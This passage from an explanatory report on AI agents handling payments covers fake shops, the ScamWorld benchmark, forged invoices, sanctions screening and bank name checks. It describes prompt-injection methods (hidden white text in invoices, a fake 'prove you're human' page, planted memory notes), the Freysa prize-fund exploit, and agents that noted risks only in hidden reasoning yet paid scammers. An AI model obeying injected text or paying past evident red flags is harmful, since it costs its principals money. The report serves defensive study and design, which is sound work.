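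The newsroom result is less alarming for two reasons. Anthropic's Logan Graham told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Claude's ordinary users get. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the agent lost track of its goals and rules because weeks of conversation had filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent is "really good" with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. An invoice agent can avoid much of this overload by starting with a fresh context for each invoice.

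### Mistakes about whether a shop is genuine

The clearest real fraud in this field involved fake websites for Russell & Bromley, a British footwear brand. RUSI recounts that the brand went into administration in January 2026 and that its buyer, Next, took down its separate website. Fraudsters then built copies of the site to attract shoppers looking for the original. In June, Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, reported that ChatGPT was recommending some of the fakes to people who asked it for shopping help.

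*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a warning that National Trading Standards, a consumer protection body for England and Wales, issued with Ask Silver, reports that copycat sites take payment for goods that never arrive. It also reports that AI recommendations bring these sites hundreds of visitors a day, but not how many of those visitors paid. This is a real fraud in which a chatbot recommended the sites and people made the purchases. An agent with permission to buy could have made both mistakes by itself.

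The warning attributes the recommendations to "poisoning", in which criminals plant documents in the data that developers use to train a model. It cites research showing that such attacks are possible, but offers no evidence that anyone carried one out here. A simpler explanation is that the chatbots found the copycat by searching the web, as they often do before answering. Once the real shop had closed, the copycat had little competition for the shop's name in search results. If that is what happened, cleaning up training data wouldn't solve the problem.

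In staged tests, AI agents have bought goods from fake shops. In 2025 the security company Guardio tested Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can click and buy for its user. For its report *Scamlexity*, Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt, then told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. In others it filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking. Guardio doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, and it sells protection against scams, so the test is best read as showing only that an agent can be deceived this way.

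Guardio also sent Comet a fake Wells Fargo email from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a real phishing page that imitated the bank's login screen to collect passwords. Comet marked the email as a task, opened the link and helped the user fill in the login form. The user never saw the sender's odd address, which was the best clue that the email was fake.

The largest test is *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), a simulation that gave agents ordinary tasks on copies of 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages and 53 legitimate ones. It used copies because scam sites disappear quickly and live ones could take real money. Every scam site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step. On a rental site, for instance, the agent had to send a $150 deposit to a private individual, and the page stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. An agent failed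 if it took the final step, even if it complained while doing so.

| Model | Fell for the scam | Completed tasks on genuine sites | Recognised scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% |

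Several of these are their makers' smaller and cheaper models, so the best available agents may do better. But the last column suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main problem. When the researchers asked the agents directly whether a site was a scam, they recognised 95% of the sites that had fooled them during a task. In 220 of the 492 failures, the agent had noted a specific risk before going ahead. For example, one site demanded 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, and an agent repeated these terms and paid.

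Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a wallet. Developers have probably trained models heavily to protect passwords, whereas paying is a normal part of shopping. An agent's good record against phishing is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse to pay a bogus fee.

The rates in practice could be higher or lower. For about half of the sites, the researchers added the telltale condition themselves because the original fraud became visible only after payment, so real scams may be harder to spot. But each test began with the agent already on the scam site, and a real agent might never have gone there. Wu and colleagues do document one route to such a site, a sponsored Google result from 2026 that led shoppers looking for a television to a fake ALDI shop.

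Agents can also lose money at a real shop that delivers. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, simulated a shop that changed its pages while five agents worked through 45 purchases. One trick added an unrequested item, such as a donation, to the cart, and another raised the total to 120% of the correct sum. Agents given only a general warning about untrustworthy sites missed these two tricks every time they reached them.

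When detailed safety rules told the agents to check the cart and the total, they missed the added items less often, in 11% to 27% of the runs that got that far, but still missed the inflated total in 75% to 100%. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may add up better, but this check doesn't need a language model because ordinary software can compare a total with the sum of its parts.

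### Mistakes about what the instructions are

Freysa, a contest held in November 2024, is an early but still useful example of how an agent can break a rule that remains in its instructions. The organisers gave an agent control of a crypto prize fund and told it never to release the money, whatever anyone said. Players paid to send it messages. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players made 482 attempts, and the last attempt won $47,316.

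The winner convinced Freysa that its function for sending money out was for accepting money coming in, rather than persuading it to drop the rule. The winner then offered a $100 donation, and Freysa called the function to accept it, paying out the whole fund. The money was real, but the organisers had put it up as a prize in a staged test.

Prompt injection, the trick used in the small company's false invoice, interferes more directly with an agent's instructions. To pay a bill, the agent gives the model its owner's instructions and the contents of the invoice as one stream of text, and nothing in it reliably separates the two. If a sentence in the invoice reads like an instruction about where to send the money, the model may follow it. The fraudster can hide the sentence from people, for example by printing it in white on a white background, while the software that extracts the text still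 picks it up.

Guardio tried the technique on Comet with a web page that looked like a "prove you're human" test. Invisible text described the test as a special version that the agent could solve for its user by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but it could have been malware. The text worked by offering the agent a way to finish its job, so a filter that looks only for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" might have missed it.

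Attackers can also plant text outside invoices and web pages. Mao and colleagues list other places that matter for payments, including news feeds, the names and descriptions of crypto tokens, and messages from other agents. Some agents also keep long-term notes, and a planted note can do damage weeks later. For example, a false note that a supplier has changed its bank account may lead the agent to pay all of that supplier's future invoices to the fraudster, even genuine ones. Researchers have also shown that one compromised agent can pass injected text on to others, which then repeat it.

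Mao and colleagues sort the threats to agents in commerce into five groups:

- the integrity of the agent's decisions, which covers prompt injection, false memories and compromised tools
- the authorisation of transactions, including spending limits and control of keys
- trust between agents
- market manipulation
- compliance with the law

The survey describes twelve "cross-layer" attacks, in which a failure in one part of the system causes harm in another and gets past the second part's defences. In the most important one for payments, planted text changes the model's decision and the wallet then signs the payment correctly. The bank or blockchain receives a valid instruction and has no technical reason to stop it. The evidence for the twelve is uneven, and the survey calls three more speculative, including one in which agents collude to obtain money held in escrow.

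Older sales tricks can also deceive agents. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated markets in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses added fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors to their descriptions, and others added injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest injections. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injection often led agents to send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also influenced the two open models.

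The same simulation revealed a weakness that a dishonest seller could exploit without lying. Agents of every kind tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. Replying first gave a seller an estimated ten- to thirtyfold advantage. The simulation used 2025 models, but the finding suggests requiring agents to collect several quotes before choosing.

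### Why agents are unusual victims

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's failures came from its training to be helpful, which made it run the shop like "a friend who just wants to be nice". A shopping agent can fail similarly even without a friendly conversation. In the ScamWorld tests, about 90% of the agents that voiced a concern but fell for the scam anyway gave the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some read a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. A user who sets a $200 budget for a hotel has not agreed to a $50 "activation charge" from a stranger, which is worth stating in the agent's instructions.

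A human clerk who doubts an invoice can call the supplier or ask the boss in person, but an agent often has only the conversation and whatever tools its operator has connected. Claudius had no sensors, so it couldn't tell what was in its own fridge. But giving an agent more access may not be enough. Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 runs. In the 492 failures, agents opened a site's terms, reviews, contact or "about" page only 13 times. Agents need an instruction to check or a procedure that requires it.

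Attackers can also keep trying. Long needed more than 140 messages to get Claudius to act as a Soviet machine, and a human shop assistant would have stopped listening much sooner. Freysa was unusual in charging for each attempt. The fee began at $10 and rose by 0.78% with each message, so the winning message cost about $420. Most agents that read incoming mail charge senders nothing. If an attack has a 1% chance of working and each attempt is independent, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

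An attacker may not have to practise on the victim, because anyone who can subscribe to the same agent can test an invoice against it in private until a version gets through, then send that version to every business that uses the agent. Guardio has since explored this kind of tuning by using an AI browser's commentary on a page to improve a scam. NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* reports that Comet fell for the resulting scam in under four minutes.

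A clerk may notice a con that fooled a clerk at another company, but ten thousand copies of an agent all share the same weakness. The copies don't always fail together, since Comet behaved differently from one run to the next on the same fake shop. Different models vary more. On 105 of the ScamWorld tasks, agents on different models identified the same main concern but made opposite decisions. A second agent that reviews payments is therefore more useful if, unlike Seymour Cash, it runs on another company's model.

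It is harder to say whether agents are easier to deceive than people. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how well online shops serve agents, cites research in which manipulative page designs steered agents more readily than they steered humans. But Wu and colleagues did not test people, who also lose large sums to online fraud. An agent that almost never gives away a password may be safer than its owner in that respect but worse at spotting an unnecessary fee.

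### Defences inside the agent

The easiest defence is to warn the agent in its instructions. Wu and colleagues added a note that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this cut the failure rate by 24 percentage points and task completion on genuine sites by only 3. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference, so a reason to check seems to help more than a reminder of the stakes. Such a note is worth including in every agent's instructions, though the scammers in this test had not designed their pages to get around it.

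Longer rules can have side effects. In the simulated shop, GPT-5.1 completed 53% of the purchases with unrequested items in the cart when it had only a general warning, but 9% under the detailed rules. With the detailed rules, it fell for the trick far less often, but it also bought very little. Operators should therefore measure failed purchases as well as bad ones.

Procedures worked better than supervision in Project Vend. Anthropic found that one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius also couldn't pay suppliers directly, so a human saw every purchase. Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation in either phase, so the results don't show how a well-protected agent would perform.

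Developers also train models to ignore instructions in documents and web pages, and add filters that look for injected text. These measures make a single attack less likely to work, but they protect much less well against repeated attempts. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen. A single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios without the safeguards and in 57.1% with them. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6, but a buyer should still ask for the success rates of both single and repeated attempts, because the first can be low when the second is high.

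Filters have a similar weakness. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A vendor's claim to block 99% of attacks therefore means little unless the attackers in the test knew how the filter worked.

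Monitoring an agent's messages can also miss risks that the agent has noticed. In 164 of the 220 ScamWorld failures where the agent had noted a specific risk, the concern appeared only in the model's internal reasoning, so the purchase would have looked routine to software that read only the messages.

A more promising approach is to assume that some injected text will fool the model and to keep that text from determining the agent's actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) splits the work between two models. One sees only the principal's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other extracts information from the untrusted documents but can't take any action. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and applies fixed rules before each step. On a standard set of test tasks, this design completed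 77% with a guarantee against the attacks it covers, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

For the small company's invoices, the plan might be to read the amount from the invoice, look up the supplier's bank account in the company's own records, and pay. Hidden text in the invoice could then falsify the amount but not redirect the money. If the plan instead takes the account number from the invoice, the agent will treat a false number as ordinary information, and only a rule against paying account numbers received by email will stop the payment. If that rule were missing, limits that the bank or wallet enforces outside the model would cap the loss.

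This design still wouldn't have protected the newsroom's vending machine from Long's board minutes, which made a false claim about who was in charge but contained no hidden command. If the principal's plan was to follow the board's decisions, the agent would have followed those in the minutes. To reject them, it needed evidence from a source other than the person who supplied the minutes.

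## What should an agent check about a counterparty before it pays?

Before it pays, an agent should establish that its principal may lawfully deal with the supplier and that the bank account on the invoice belongs to that supplier. Fraudsters mostly target the second check. In what British banks call an invoice or mandate scam, a criminal persuades a victim who owes money to a real supplier to send it to a different account. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses from these scams at £41.3 million in 2025, across 2,305 cases. Business accounts suffered 68% of the losses, averaging about £23,000 per case. In the US, the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, reports $3 billion of losses in 2025 from business email compromise, a broader category in which criminals use hacked or imitated email accounts to obtain payments.

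Criminals who send false invoices have often broken into an email account first, so the invoice can arrive from the supplier's real address in the middle of a genuine conversation. Examining the invoice may help, but the agent also needs evidence that didn't come with it.

### The checks in order

| Step | What a pass shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the company in an official register | The company exists and is active | Whether the sender has any connection with it |
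| 2. Match it to a legal entity identifier, if it has one | Which of several similar companies it is, and often its parent | Most small companies, which have no identifier |
| 3. Screen the company and its owners against sanctions lists | No known party is on a list | Hidden owners |
| 4. Match the account name to the payee | The receiving bank holds the account under that name | A fraudster whose account has the expected name |
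| 5. Compare the invoice with past dealings | The invoice fits the supplier's usual pattern | First invoices, and good copies of real ones |
| 6. Confirm new bank details through an independent contact | The supplier recognises the account | A dishonest employee at the supplier |

The agent should first search the company register by company number, going to the register directly and not through a link in the invoice. A match does little to confirm who sent the invoice, because anyone can copy a real company's name and number from its website. The search is more useful when it fails, for example because the company dissolved last year or the number belongs to a different business. The search also gives the agent the exact legal name, which it needs for the later steps. "Smith Plumbing" on an invoice may be registered as J. Smith Services Ltd, or it may be a sole trader, who in Britain won't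 appear in the company register.

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for an organisation, listed in a free public database. Companies need one mainly to trade securities and derivatives, so a large software supplier probably has one and a local plumber doesn't. A missing LEI is therefore no reason for suspicion. The database marks an entry as lapsed if the holder doesn't renew it every year, so the agent should check the status as well as the name. The database also records parent companies, but it identifies them by accounting rules and doesn't name individual owners.

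### Sanctions screening and the 50 percent rule

Software can compare the supplier, its directors and its known owners with the official lists at almost no cost. It should repeat the comparison on the day of each payment because the lists change. If it finds a possible match, the payment should not go out until a person has reviewed the match.

An agent should check a company's owners against sanctions lists, as well as the company's own name. Under the 50 percent rule of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, a company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, even if the company itself isn't on any list. Americans may not deal with a blocked company and must freeze any of its property that they hold. OFAC has added owners' stakes together since August 2014. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*, a law firm's note on that change,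 quotes OFAC's example of a company that is blocked because two blocked persons each own 25% of it.

A simple program can misjudge indirect stakes. Suppose a blocked person owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. OFAC treats A as blocked, and therefore B too, because a blocked company owns half of B. Software that multiplies the stakes, as the EU's test for beneficial owners does, would calculate a 25% stake and clear B.

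An agent can also add up ownership shares correctly and still clear the wrong party. Another law firm, Davis Polk, discusses OFAC's guidance on sham transactions and several enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 that involved an American trust. OFAC treated the trust as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, although that person owned less than 50% of it. Davis Polk sees this as in tension with the 50 percent rule, and it leaves businesses without a clear line. British law counts control as well as ownership above 50%, which is more consistent but no easier to check, because registers record shares better than influence.

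A shopping agent may also find that the cheapest seller is in a sanctioned country. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* suggests combining the card network's record of a seller's trade with the seller's home country, internet location and shipping data.

### Liability without fault

OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, meaning without having to show fault, as JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* explains. When an agent makes the payment, the breach is its principal's. The principal is liable even if the agent searched the right list but failed to recognise a different spelling of a Russian name. A company outside the US can also be liable if it causes an American bank to break the rules, for example when a British company pays a blocked supplier in dollars through that bank.

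Most American sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The maximum civil penalty under the act is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the transaction's value, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation* reports that the fixed sum rose to $377,700 on 15 January 2025. It would normally have risen again in 2026, but a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data needed to calculate the increase. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

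That maximum applies to each violation, so twenty $900 payments to one blocked supplier could in theory cost $7.6 million. OFAC's enforcement guidelines lead to much smaller penalties for ordinary mistakes. For a $900 payment in a case that is not "egregious", the calculation starts at $450, half the value of the transaction, if the company reports itself, and at $1,000 if it doesn't. In an egregious case, it can start as high as the statutory maximum, or half of that if the company reports itself.

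OFAC then adjusts the figure, partly on the basis of the company's compliance programme. A good programme can reduce the penalty, though not by a fixed amount, and a poor one can increase it. OFAC's 2019 framework describes five components of a programme: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. The programme can also affect whether OFAC finds the case egregious, because that depends largely on whether the company was reckless and what its managers knew.

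For a company that uses an agent, good evidence would include records of each screening and regular tests with names known to be on the lists. But if the records show that the agent noted a sanctioned owner and then paid anyway, as many agents in the ScamWorld tests did with other risks, OFAC could argue that the company had reason to know.

### Matching the account name

Name matching tests whether an account belongs to the expected payee. Under the UK's Confirmation of Payee, when a customer sets up a new payee, the customer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account number belong together. The euro area has had a similar service, Verification of Payee, since October 2025. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the payee's bank gives one of four answers: match, close match, no match or verification not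 possible. After a close match, the payer sees the name on the account.

The bank's check is only as reliable as the name the agent submits. Suppose a false invoice says that a supplier now collects payment through "Northgate Collections Ltd", a company the fraudster owns. If the agent copies that name and its account number from the invoice, the bank will correctly report a match. The agent should instead submit the legal name from the register or the company's own supplier records. EU law also allows matching by an identifier such as an LEI where both banks support it, which avoids spelling problems. Businesses can opt out of the check for payments they submit in batches, but a company whose agent pays invoices this way should keep the check on.

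Nearly all British and most European bank transfers now go through firms that offer the check. The Payment Systems Regulator says Confirmation of Payee covers more than 99% of payments on Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, with over two million checks a day. EPC (2026), an update from the European Payments Council, reports 2,768 payment firms in the EU scheme in April. American banks have no general legal duty to offer an equivalent.

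The evidence that name matching reduces fraud is mixed. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) examined scam payments sent by customers of the six largest British banking groups. It compared payments to firms that had name matching with payments to firms that didn't, counting only the types of scam that the check might stop. Between the third quarter of 2020 and the end of 2021, these scams fell by 17% in value and 43% in number at firms with the check, relative to the others. By the second quarter of 2022, the regulator could find no effect.

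Even the early figures may be too favourable. Firms without the check handled less than 5% of Faster Payments transactions but received 15% to 20% of the money lost to these scams, and the regulator saw some evidence that fraudsters were moving to them. When a scam moves from a firm with the check to one without it, the comparison improves but the victim still loses the money. Some payment firms also told the regulator that fraudsters had learned to persuade customers to ignore the warning. Almost every firm now takes part, so fraudsters have fewer firms to move to, and the check may work better than it did in 2022.

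Later figures don't settle this. Losses to invoice and mandate scams fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, but banks introduced many other controls in those years. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which victims send the money themselves, was about 21% lower on Faster Payments after October 2024 than in 2023. It attributes much of the fall to a new rule that makes banks reimburse victims, and did not evaluate name matching.

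Name matching has a better record with honest mistakes. The value of payments that customers of the six banking groups accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35% in the first full year. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) gives a slightly lower estimate, a fall of between a quarter and a third as a share of all Faster Payments. Agents make such mistakes too. If an agent invents an account number, as Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did, the name is unlikely to match. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes a February 2026 survey in which half of the Latvians who had noticed the EU check said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers, though the survey didn't separate fraud from typing errors.

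The main drawback of name checks is false alarms. *Confirmation of Payee is coming, but will it protect bank customers* (Bentham's Gaze, 2019) predicted before the British launch that many warnings would be wrong, for example because the payer knows the payee by a different name from the one on the account. People who see many irrelevant warnings are less likely to notice an important one. An AI model might also learn to explain mismatches away, so ordinary software should decide whether the payment proceeds. If the name matches, the payment continues to the other checks. Any of the other three results puts it on hold.

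None of this works for a stablecoin payment to a self-custody wallet, which is not held at a bank. Lazard and colleagues compare such wallets to cash. The agent can still screen the wallet's address against sanctions lists and compare it with one the supplier confirmed earlier.

### Past dealings and the phone call

Comparing an invoice with earlier ones takes little effort and catches many problems. Ordinary software can check the account number, amount, invoice number and purchase order, and flag any changes. It must use records that incoming mail can't alter. A criminal who has read the supplier's email can copy its usual wording and prices, and may know which order is due for payment. But the criminal has to change the account number, or the money will go to the real supplier.

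Someone should therefore confirm a new account number with the supplier before the agent uses it. The Payment Systems Regulator similarly advises consumers to hang up on callers who claim to be from their bank and to contact the organisation through its public contact details. A business should call a phone number it had on file before the new details arrived, since the number on a false invoice will reach the fraudster. Asking the supplier to read out its account number is also better than reading out the new one for confirmation, because a busy person may simply say yes.

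A company has no phone number on file for a new supplier, so it has to find one independently, perhaps through a trade body or another customer. The supplier's website is weaker evidence because it may be fake.

### When is a check worth its cost?

The automatic checks cost so little that the agent can run them on every payment. A phone call takes up someone's time, so the company can decide when to make one by comparing the cost of the call with the expected loss, which is the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount at risk.

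Suppose a call costs £4 and an invoice is for £900. If the bank details have changed, assume a 5% chance of fraud. The expected loss is 0.05 × £900, or £45, so the call is worthwhile. If the details are the same as last month, assume a 0.02% chance. The expected loss is then £0.18, and a call would waste almost £4. The break-even probability is £4 ÷ £900, about 0.44%, or one invoice in 225.

These probabilities are assumptions, but the result for changed details doesn't depend on their accuracy. British businesses recovered about 38% of the money they lost to invoice and mandate scams in 2025, according to UK Finance. At that recovery rate, the expected loss falls from £45 to about £28. If the call detects only nine frauds in ten, it is still worth about £25, six times its cost. A company can replace the assumptions with its own figures once it has recorded how many changes of bank details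 turned out to be false.

Sanctions law has no exemption for small payments, so a company should check every counterparty against the sanctions lists. It can reasonably spend more effort on a supplier with owners in a high-risk country.

### Why a limit on each payment isn't enough

A company might have a person review every payment of £1,000 or more. A fraudster who learns or guesses the threshold can send twenty invoices for £900 each and collect £18,000 without review. KPMG's warning signs for agents include this pattern of many small transfers just under the thresholds, timed to avoid limits on speed and amount across different payment systems.

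The expected-loss calculation is also wrong if the company applies it to each invoice separately. Twenty invoices that ask for payment to the same new account are probably all genuine or all false. At a 5% chance of fraud, the expected loss on the batch is £900, and a single £4 call would check them all. The company should therefore apply the calculation to the account, using the total it expects to pay into it before the next check. Even with unchanged details and a 0.02% chance of fraud, £18,000 of payments have an expected loss of £3.60, nearly enough to justify a call.

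The company needs cumulative limits as well as a limit on each payment. A limit for each account stops a fraudster who has all the money sent to one account, but not one who uses twenty accounts in the names of twenty suppliers. A second limit should therefore cover all recently added or changed accounts together, whichever payment method the agent uses. If that limit is £2,000 a week, two of the £900 invoices get through and the third waits for a person, so the company loses £1,800 instead of £18,000.

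### Controls that must sit outside the model

These limits have to be in software that the model can't change, such as the bank's payment system or the company's accounting package, because text in an invoice can override limits written into the agent's instructions. KPMG recommends firm boundaries on what an agent can do, with whom, how fast and for how much, and human approval for high-risk actions.

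A list of approved payees is the most effective of these controls for regular bills. The agent can pay only the accounts on the list, and only a person can add to it. Hidden text in an invoice might cause the agent to try to pay a fraudster, but the bank would refuse the payment. The control fails if the agent has a login that lets it edit the list, or if a person adds the fraudster's account without checking. A card with a low total limit makes more sense for a shopping agent that has to buy from unfamiliar sellers.

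Variable recurring payments in the UK are suitable for spending caps. The customer gives an authorised provider standing permission to send payments within agreed limits, which the bank enforces. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports less fraud on these than on single payments. But customers have used them largely to move money between their own accounts, which is safer anyway, so the caps may explain little of the difference.

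A waiting period gives the real supplier a chance to object. The company can hold the first payment to a new or changed account for two days and notify the supplier using its old contact details. A phone call is safer than an email because a criminal may be reading the supplier's email. Frontier Economics notes that British payment firms have been able to hold outgoing payments for longer since 30 October 2024, but only if they suspect fraud or dishonesty. A £900 payment from an agent that pays bills every day may not look suspicious to the bank, so the company needs its own waiting period. The main drawback is an occasional late payment, which the agent can avoid by starting work on invoices before they are due.

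### Does human approval catch fraud?

People catch frauds that automatic systems miss. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, staff in bank branches learn to recognise customers who may be victims of fraud, and then call the police. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025, from 12,034 emergency calls. In one case, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to the branch because the company wanted another £15,000. A member of staff raised the alarm, and the police arrested two people waiting outside in a van.

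That success depended on trained staff who could see the customers and ask questions. Even so, customers lost £35.8 million in 2025 through scam payments they made in branches. An owner who approves an agent's payments on a phone has much less information. Criminals can also target the approver. In CEO fraud, they pose as a senior manager and tell staff to make an urgent payment. British banks recorded only 197 cases in 2025, but the average loss was just over £28,000.

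Approving payments also becomes routine. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested this with an imitation banking app. Nearly 9,000 British adults each completed three payment tasks, one of them fraudulent, with a financial incentive to make the genuine payments and refuse the false one. The basic app showed warnings like those banks already used. Adding stronger warnings, which stressed the possible loss and what other people do, cut the share who fell for the fraud by 18%. When the fraud came third instead of first, the stronger warnings no longer had a significant effect, because people had started to ignore them after two payments.

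Another version of the app worked much better. It warned people only about risky payments and gave them prominent buttons to cancel or postpone, and its users were 81% less likely to fall for the fraud. Buttons of this kind also kept working, making people 94% less likely to fall for the fraud when it came third. The experiment probably overstates what a company would achieve, because a third of the payments were fraudulent and the participants knew they were in a study. Someone who approves an agent's bills might see one false invoice in several years, which makes it much harder to stay alert. The participants were also making payments themselves rather than approving an agent's.

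The results still suggest how to design an approval request. The agent should ask only about unusual payments, in line with the Financial Stability Board's call for risk-based triggers. The request should show the old and new account numbers side by side, along with the result of the name check, and "hold until I've called" should be as easy to press as "approve". The payment software should generate the request from the company's records, because an agent that has been deceived by a false invoice will write a reassuring summary of it. The company can also add an invented invoice with changed bank details to the queue every month or so and record whether the approver stops it.

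## How can an agent tell whether a document is genuine?

An agent can inspect a document for signs of forgery or check it with whoever issued it. Inspection works on any document, but it misses many forgeries and raises false alarms. Checking with the issuer is much more reliable, but it only works if the issuer signs its documents or keeps records the agent can access.

### Altered, issued and true

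Whether a document is genuine depends on whether anyone has altered it, whether the stated issuer issued it, and whether what it says is true. A document can fail any one of these checks and still pass the other two.

| Document | Unaltered? | From the stated issuer? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice with the right figures, which an employee makes after losing a garage's real one | Yes | No | Yes |
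| A year-old company extract that names a director who has since left | Yes | Yes | No longer |
| A year-old company extract into which someone has typed the new director's name | No | Yes, originally | Yes |
| A real supplier's invoice for goods it never supplied | Yes | Yes | No |

Most fraudulent documents fail more than one check, but an agent can make a mistake if it assumes that a document that passes one check would pass the others. An invoice for goods that were never supplied is especially hard to detect, because it will pass every technical test of the file. The agent can detect it only by checking a record of what arrived at the warehouse.

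### What inspection looks for

The simplest check is to compare the document's layout with earlier documents from the same issuer. A changed logo or typeface may be a sign of forgery, but a forger who has a real invoice can copy both.

A PDF also contains metadata, such as the program that made the file and the dates it was created and modified. Some editing programs add changes to the end of the file and leave the earlier version in place, where software can recover it. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a system that learns an issuer's usual metadata, fonts, revisions and QR code, then looks for departures from them. The forgery techniques in its tests include restoring the original metadata and reusing a font already on the page, so a clean result doesn't prove much. Genuine documents can also look suspicious. Adding a digital signature creates a revision,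 so a rule against revised PDFs would reject some of the most trustworthy ones.

Arithmetic is easier to check. Ordinary software can add up an invoice, recalculate the tax and test the check digits in an international bank account number. A language model can help write these tests without running them. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) adapts models to write plausibility checks in Python. Once someone has reviewed the code, it gives the same result for the same invoice every time, and instructions hidden in the invoice can't change that result.

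Specialist detectors look for traces that editing or image generation leaves in the pixels. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Natural Images* that these traces are spread unevenly across a document. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one detector caught 63% of AI-made images when it examined areas dense with text, but 45% when it examined areas without text. Many detectors look only at the centre of an image, which may be blank on an invoice.

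### How well models and people find forgeries

Multimodal models, which can take images as well as text, differ greatly in how well they tell genuine documents from fakes. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 935 AI-made receipts and 300 real ones. Thirty people also rated how realistic the receipts looked, and the researchers counted a score of three or less out of five as "fake".

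| Judge | AI-made receipts caught | Real receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |

Grok 4 caught nearly all the fakes because it called almost every receipt fake. All five models are older than today's best, so how much they differed is more informative than how they ranked.

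The main clue was bad arithmetic. The image generator drew plausible numbers without calculating them, and Claude reported an arithmetic error on 97% of the fake receipts. The people had little chance of noticing these errors, since they were asked to judge appearance and typically spent 14 seconds on each image. A forger can easily remove this clue by doing the sums first. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models would still do well by spotting visual flaws or implausible addresses, but they did not test the models on fake receipts with correct sums.

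A single changed number is much harder to find. *AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used commercial image tools to change one field on each of 4,061 real receipts and forms, at about a cent per edit. It scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine document, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.51. Two specialist detectors scored 0.75 and 0.56, compared with 0.96 and 0.98 on older kinds of forgery.

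Training detectors on documents helps, but not with every kind of forgery. In September 2026, Fu and colleagues built a larger test with 27,000 AI-made document images from 13 generation methods. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that they trained on documents averaged 85%, but its accuracy fell to exactly 50% when they used Google's Nano Banana 2 to edit documents that had never been on paper. That is a serious gap for agents that pay bills, because most invoices now start as digital files.

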